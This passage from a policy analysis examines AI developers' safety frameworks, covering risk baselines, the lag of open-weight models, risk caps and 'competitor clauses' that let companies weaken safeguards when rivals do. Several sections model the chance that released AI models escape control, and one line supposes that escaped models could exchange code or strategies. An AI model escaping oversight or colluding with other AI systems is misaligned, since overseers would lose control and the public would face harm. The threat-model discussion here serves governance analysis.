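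Like DeepSeek, the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November takes its red lines from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release whenever a model crosses a red line, and offering only staged or restricted access to models in a middle zone. They also want stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. If the red line corresponded to 4%, the developer of the second 4.5% model would have to hold it back, whatever its competitors had done.

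The framework's thresholds can change with society's defenses, so a model that is too dangerous now could become acceptable once software makers patch faster or DNA synthesis companies screen more orders. The second developer could then release its model without treating the breach as the new baseline. But the amount of testing still depends on how far the model trails the best closed models, and open models usually trail them.

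### How far open models lag

The lag between closed and open models largely determines how often a developer ends up in the second developer's position. Hedlin cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Hedlin also says the overall gap is narrowing.

Suppose a better closed model comes out every three months. With open-weight models four to seven months behind, anyone can download a model as capable after one or two more closed releases. The leading company's safeguards therefore keep new abilities from most attackers for only four to seven months. When a company a year behind releases a model, equally capable weights are probably on the internet already. Developers that far behind therefore face the hard case, which is rare at the frontier, with nearly every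 release.

The lag can also give a false sense of safety because it compares what models can do without accounting for safeguards, which limit what attackers can get them to do. Suppose the best closed model would give attackers a 5.5% success rate without safeguards but only 3.0% with them, and no open model does better than 3.0%. A new open model at 4.5% would be behind the closed frontier but would become the attackers' best tool. Under the scale in Tse and colleagues' framework, it could get lighter testing if it was far enough behind. DeepSeek's policy handles this case better because a model that beats the strongest open one counts as L2 even if closed models are well ahead.

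A figure for the gap in cybersecurity is weak evidence about the gap in biology, and other estimates measure something else. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind the United States because it has less computing power. The founders' estimate concerns the two countries' overall positions, so it doesn't contradict a lag of several months on a set of tests. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a worsening shortage of computing power could widen the gap again.

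Cheung and Wang also see Beijing moving toward rules under which companies could freely publish models with basic abilities but would need a security review for frontier models. The most sensitive models would stay within China. If the reviews use a fixed standard, fewer companies will be able to act as the rule breaker. If the reviews only compare each model with what is already available, the drift could continue with government approval.

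### Sharing the burden

For risks that add up, regulators could divide the risk allowed under a cap among companies instead of leaving it to whoever releases first. With a 5% cap on the chance that any model escapes, each of five companies could get a share of 1 percentage point. One might use its share on a single model with a 1% chance of escaping, while another released two models with a 0.5% chance each. Even if all five companies released two such models, the total risk would be 4.9%, within the cap. Companies would have a reason to make each model safer, since they could then release more. Regulators would have to reserve some shares for newcomers, and auctioning shares would favor richer companies.

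Giving each developer a share of the cap makes little sense when attackers pick the best tool, because a model that only matches the leader uses up no more of the cap. A common ceiling is fairer in that case. Shares also don't help with a developer that breaks the rules, because it releases without asking for one.

Governments could also impose duties on models that are already out. They might give every company a year to bring its older models up to the standard for new ones or withdraw them. If a company withdraws one of the five models with a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes falls from 4.9% to 3.9%, which leaves room for a newcomer to release a similar model. The newcomer might pay for the withdrawal, as happens with clean air permits. Duties on existing models would reduce the advantage of releasing early, including the gain from rushing out a model before the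 rules take effect.

It would not work on weights that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues see checks by hosting sites and companies that deploy the models as the main controls left at that stage. Removing a dangerous model from the largest sites would make it harder to find, but determined attackers would still get copies.

Staged access is the most practical option for the second developer. Thinking Machines Lab suggests steps such as a monitored online service, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and access for vetted defenders, with each step depending on the evidence so far. Customers get the model early, and the developer can still decide against publishing the weights. However, running these stages is expensive for a small research group that can train a model but can't run it for thousands of users. The steps also can't take too long. If open models are four to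 seven months behind, defenders who spend a year testing a frontier model in private will still be testing it when attackers download an equal one.

Finally, a regulator could update a dated snapshot on a published schedule, such as every two years, so that nobody could move the date just because a model had failed. Total risk could still rise, but how fast it rose would no longer depend on how many models came out. If the tolerance is 2 points, the limit rises by at most 2 points every two years, while ten releases in the same period under the moving baseline could add 5. If the regulator also halved the tolerance at each update, the increases would be 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 4 points. A series that started from a snapshot of 2.0% would then stay below 6%.

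The regulator would still have to decide whether the next snapshot should include the rule breaker's model. Including it makes the breach part of the baseline after two years at most, while leaving it out makes the snapshot less realistic each time somebody breaks the rules. One compromise would be to include the model only if its weights can't be recalled, and to cut the tolerance by the amount the breach added to the success rate. In the example, the breach added 1.5 points, so the new snapshot would be 4.5% and the new tolerance 0.5 points. The second developer could then release its model, and the next developer would have room for one more small increase.

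## Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards when a rival does

A company can measure every model against a fixed baseline and still weaken its safeguards when a rival does. The baseline applies only to the tests in its safety framework, while a competitor clause changes the protections the framework requires.

OpenAI's framework can work this way. Suppose the 4.5% model in the last example counts as High when OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. It will stay High whatever anyone else releases, and OpenAI would normally have to protect it well enough to limit attackers to, say, 3.0%. But once attackers can reach 4.5% with the rule breaker's freely available weights, OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to consider weaker protection, even though the model is still High.

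### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added the clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the safeguards it requires against that type of danger, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
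3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

The clause soon drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. The second condition is its weakest part because OpenAI does not define "meaningfully". The condition amounts to a marginal risk test with no stated limit on added risk, and the baseline already includes the rival's careless release.

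Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those models are protected. OpenAI does not state how much weight the group gives these factors. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, without OpenAI having to meet any of the clause's four conditions.

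In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It keeps the 2021 baseline but has no competitor clause, and it rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Because SB 53 binds developers to their published frameworks, OpenAI could break the law if it used the older document's competitor clause and left more risk than the newer document accepts. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, a level the competitor clause also covers.

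OpenAI may have changed the April 2025 wording since. It announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, mentions a new OpenAI framework of November 18 for managing safety over a model's life cycle.

There is no well-known case of a company using a competitor clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, but a company that has made no such promise could use one quietly or rewrite its framework instead. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

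### Anthropic's old clause and its new commitments

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help with defense. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, the company adopted a much broader clause, which was still in version 2.2 of May 2025.

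| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
| Proof required | Rigorous confirmation | Not specified |
| Effect on total risk | No meaningful increase | Anthropic assumes its own contribution would be small |
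| Lowest level allowed | Above the rival's safeguards | Not specified |
| What the company must disclose | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | The overall risk from AI systems, including its own |
| Political action | None | Invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |

Anthropic could therefore lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level based on a forecast. But it had to press for regulation that would bring the total risk back down, which OpenAI's clause does not require.

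By version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic had dropped this clause and made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
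- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, or will be able to when its model arrives, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

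None of these covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind, which is the situation the old clause addressed. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't because one competitor is careless. Anthropic could still choose to pause. The old policy required strong safeguards by default, though a careless rival could justify an exception. Anthropic now promises the strictest standard only when its competitors are clearly behind or are careful themselves.

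However, the new policy is firmer than the old one on known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections regardless of what other companies do, whereas the 2025 clause would have allowed it to lower them.

The first two commitments also depend on what counts as "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The commitments might therefore apply to a model that Anthropic is about to develop, but not to Claude Mythos 5.2.

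In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, though it thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. That is fair, but an honest statement that a company will not act alone does not change the total risk.

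### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Williams and colleagues quote similar provisions from other companies as of October 2025. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed this sentence in September but kept the option to adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It also noted that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

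Meta and Microsoft build the comparison into their assessment of the model itself. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, two models that could each enable the same attack would both fall below the threshold. Microsoft's comparison with available tools can have a similar effect. Neither company needs a separate clause for lowering safeguards, because a rival's release can keep a new model below the threshold for the strictest ones.

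### Checking a rival's capability and safeguards

A company has to establish three things before it can say that matching a careless rival is harmless. Williams and colleagues point out that the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would establish any of them.

Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models have crossed the threshold. Even with inside access, METR could call it only "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A company judging a rival's model would mostly have the rival's publications, which may be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

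**The rival's safeguards are weaker.** This is hard to verify. Companies keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't work around them. Others, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, are hard to detect by using the finished model. Two companies may also get equally good results from different techniques, so a missing technique doesn't prove that a model is poorly protected. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

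If a company misjudges its rival, the mistake will probably favor loosening its own safeguards. Overestimating the rival's capability and underestimating the rival's safeguards both make the clause seem to apply, and commercial pressure gives the company a reason to make both mistakes. Rivals could agree to test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a careless rival has little reason to cooperate.

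Open-weight models are easier to check, because anyone can download one, test it and see how quickly its refusals can be removed. A competitor clause limited to open-weight models would avoid many of these errors. But the company must also show that its own change would not raise total risk, which is harder.

### Whether total risk would stay the same

For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which a company could match a rival's weak safeguards without raising total risk.

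Attackers have to know about the rival's model, a condition that Williams and colleagues call questionable. Attackers may not realize that the model can help them, or may use a more famous product instead.

Switching to the rival's model also has to be easy, a condition they question too. Switching is usually easy between two online chatbots, but it can be difficult if the other model is open-weight and needs powerful hardware.

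Suppose people attempt 200 attacks a year. Attackers succeed 4.5% of the time with the rival's open-weight model and 3.0% of the time with a well-guarded online model. If only 80 attempts involve people who know about the open model and can run it, and the other 120 use the online model, the expected number of successful attacks is 7.2 (80 × 4.5% + 120 × 3.0%). If the online company then lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, all 200 attempts have a 4.5% chance of success and the expected number rises to 9. The number rises because more attackers have access to a tool as good as the open model, even though the best available tool has not improved.

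Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using both models together, and Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold. An attacker might use a capable, well-guarded model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job, and an unguarded model for the openly malicious parts. Weakening the first model's safeguards would let it help with the malicious parts as well.

The reasoning is even less convincing for accidents, where harm grows with the number of users. Suppose weak safeguards lead to serious harm for 1 in 100,000 users a year, such as through bad medical advice, and strong ones reduce this to 1 in a million. A careless company with 10 million users harms 100 people a year, and a careful one with 50 million harms 50. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, it harms 500 people a year, and the total rises from 150 to 600. This is a good argument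 against comparing with competitors in general, but it has less force against OpenAI's clause, which covers only severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

Loss of control is closer to what the clauses cover. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and note that a second one could double the probability. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one gets out of control is:

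1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Suppose the second company's safeguards had been holding its own model's risk to 0.1%. The total risk was then about 1.1% (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), so matching the rival's 1% adds almost 0.9 percentage points. Staying slightly safer than the rival barely helps. If the company lets its risk rise to 0.9%, the total is still 1.89%.

The two risks may not be independent, because companies build their models with similar methods. If a shared flaw meant that both models would escape or neither would, the total risk would stay at 1%. A company would need good evidence of such a flaw before relying on this argument, and the same evidence would be a strong reason not to release its model. Williams and colleagues also warn that escaped models could exchange code or strategies and do more damage together.

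### The defense of matching a careless rival

A company that keeps its safeguards may get little in return. In the rule-breaker example, if every attacker can use the open-weight model, a second company's safeguards prevent no attacks. Safeguards also use computing power and can delay training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A rival that skipped the monitoring and pauses could train sooner and serve customers more cheaply.

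OpenAI accepted these drawbacks even though a competitor might not have, so competition doesn't make restraint impossible. Safeguards can also bring benefits that partly offset these drawbacks. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early investment prepares a company for later regulation.

The calculation also assumes that the rival will act the same way whatever the company does. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but companies do copy each other. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that two of its internal safety reports parallel ones that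 Anthropic introduced.

Competitor clauses may have spread in a similar way. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April 2025. The dates don't prove that anyone copied. But if strict safeguards influence rivals, loose ones probably do too, and a company should count that effect when it estimates its marginal risk.

A more radical defense starts from very high risks. It holds that catastrophe may be overdetermined, meaning that it would probably happen whether or not one particular company took part. An example from a 2026 online debate about marginal risk has several developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building AI capable of killing everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making that AI safe. The first to succeed determines the outcome, because a safe AI would stop later dangerous ones. With n developers,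 the chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 90%:

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 points to the total risk, far less than the roughly one-third share that a simple estimate would assign to each of the three developers.

But the same is true of all three developers, as it was of the ten in the earlier example. Their separate contributions add up to less than 9 points, although the risk would fall by 89 points if they all stopped together.

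The overdetermination argument for excusing a release also works only if catastrophe is already likely. If three independent models each carry a 1% risk, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third model adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

At that level of risk, a developer that believed the numbers would not want to go ahead even if it had no competitors. The companies would then have largely the same interests, and each would be willing to stop if it could trust the others to stop too. Agreement is harder when the risk is small enough that a company would rather race ahead while the others hold back. So although the numbers make one company's restraint look pointless, they also make an agreement more attractive to all of them.

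Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, though exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold all the owners liable, because otherwise a person harmed by many careless companies could recover nothing from any of them. An AI company that recognized a danger, installed safeguards and then weakened them would find it particularly hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

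### Whether staying "more protective" stops the slide

Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one careless company leads many others to lower their safeguards at the same time. OpenAI wrote its fourth condition to prevent this. Whether it would work depends on how accurately companies can measure each other's safeguards.

Suppose five careful companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. If all five have OpenAI's condition and measure perfectly, they can drop to 51% but no further. The condition keeps them from pushing each other below the sixth company, but the limit still depends on the least careful company in the industry. The share of dangerous requests that each of the five lets through can rise from 1% to 49%. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and it leaves "meaningfully"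 undefined.

Measurement errors can keep the slide going even when neither company is careless. Suppose two companies both block 90% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other by 5 percentage points and aims to stay 1 point above its estimate. The first company thinks the second is at 85% and lowers its own safeguards to 86%. The second then thinks the first is at 81% and goes down to 82%. Each adjustment puts a company 4 points below the other's actual level, which is the error minus the margin. After ten adjustments one of the companies is at 50%, although each believed throughout that it was the more careful one.

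A margin larger than the likely error would prevent this. If each company had to stay 6 points above its estimate, the first would have to block 91% and could not lower its safeguards. OpenAI's condition has no minimum margin. Rigorously confirming the rival's behavior and sharing information, as OpenAI promises to do, could reduce the error, but only if the rival also shares enough to correct mistaken estimates.

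Comparing safeguards also leaves out differences in capability. A model that blocks 60% of dangerous requests can still do more harm than one that blocks 50% if its help in the remaining cases is much more useful. The fourth condition alone therefore slows the decline but doesn't reliably limit the risk.

### Rules for every developer

Williams and colleagues observe that an airline can't persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards by pointing out that a competitor has had more fatal crashes. The same standards apply to all airlines, so a careful airline has less to fear from a careless competitor.

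According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice appears to let companies consider open-weight models when deciding how well to secure their own models. The Code is less clear about whether companies may do the same with safety measures such as refusals.

It makes sense to treat security separately. Security mainly protects a model's weights from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing weights if better ones are free to download. This argument holds only if the open model is at least as useful for every dangerous purpose that matters. A model that is better at general programming may still be worse at virology. An online service with weak refusals is different because it could reach many people who could not run an open model.

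In the United States, Amodei proposed legislation on November 30 based on five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators would help most with the problem behind competitor clauses, which is that companies can't inspect each other's models and safeguards. If one independent body had staff with employee-like access at several companies, it could make those comparisons. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

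A binding rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one, as the speed limit shows. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve future models, with a regulator able to extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own and has postponed training its newest model by at least six weeks. Both delays give its rivals time to catch up. If every developer had to wait 90 days, they would all move more slowly, but the rule wouldn't make any of them fall behind.

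Anthropic had proposed more detailed rules for frontier developers in June. According to The Decoder, companies would have to publish risk reports at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator, and the government could block risky models. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. OpenAI supports binding rules too. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for the leading companies to act jointly and for government measures that change their incentives.

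Both companies would benefit commercially from some of these rules. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that large US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business. This is a reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but the coordination problem is still real. Even a company that wanted to keep its safeguards would want its competitors to have the same duty.

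Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but could advance after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

Lawmakers would still have to work out much of the detail of a binding rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier OpenAI proposal for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds, or who would assess it. If a law required every company to have "adequate" safeguards without settling these points, regulators would have to make the same uncertain comparisons that companies now make under their own clauses.
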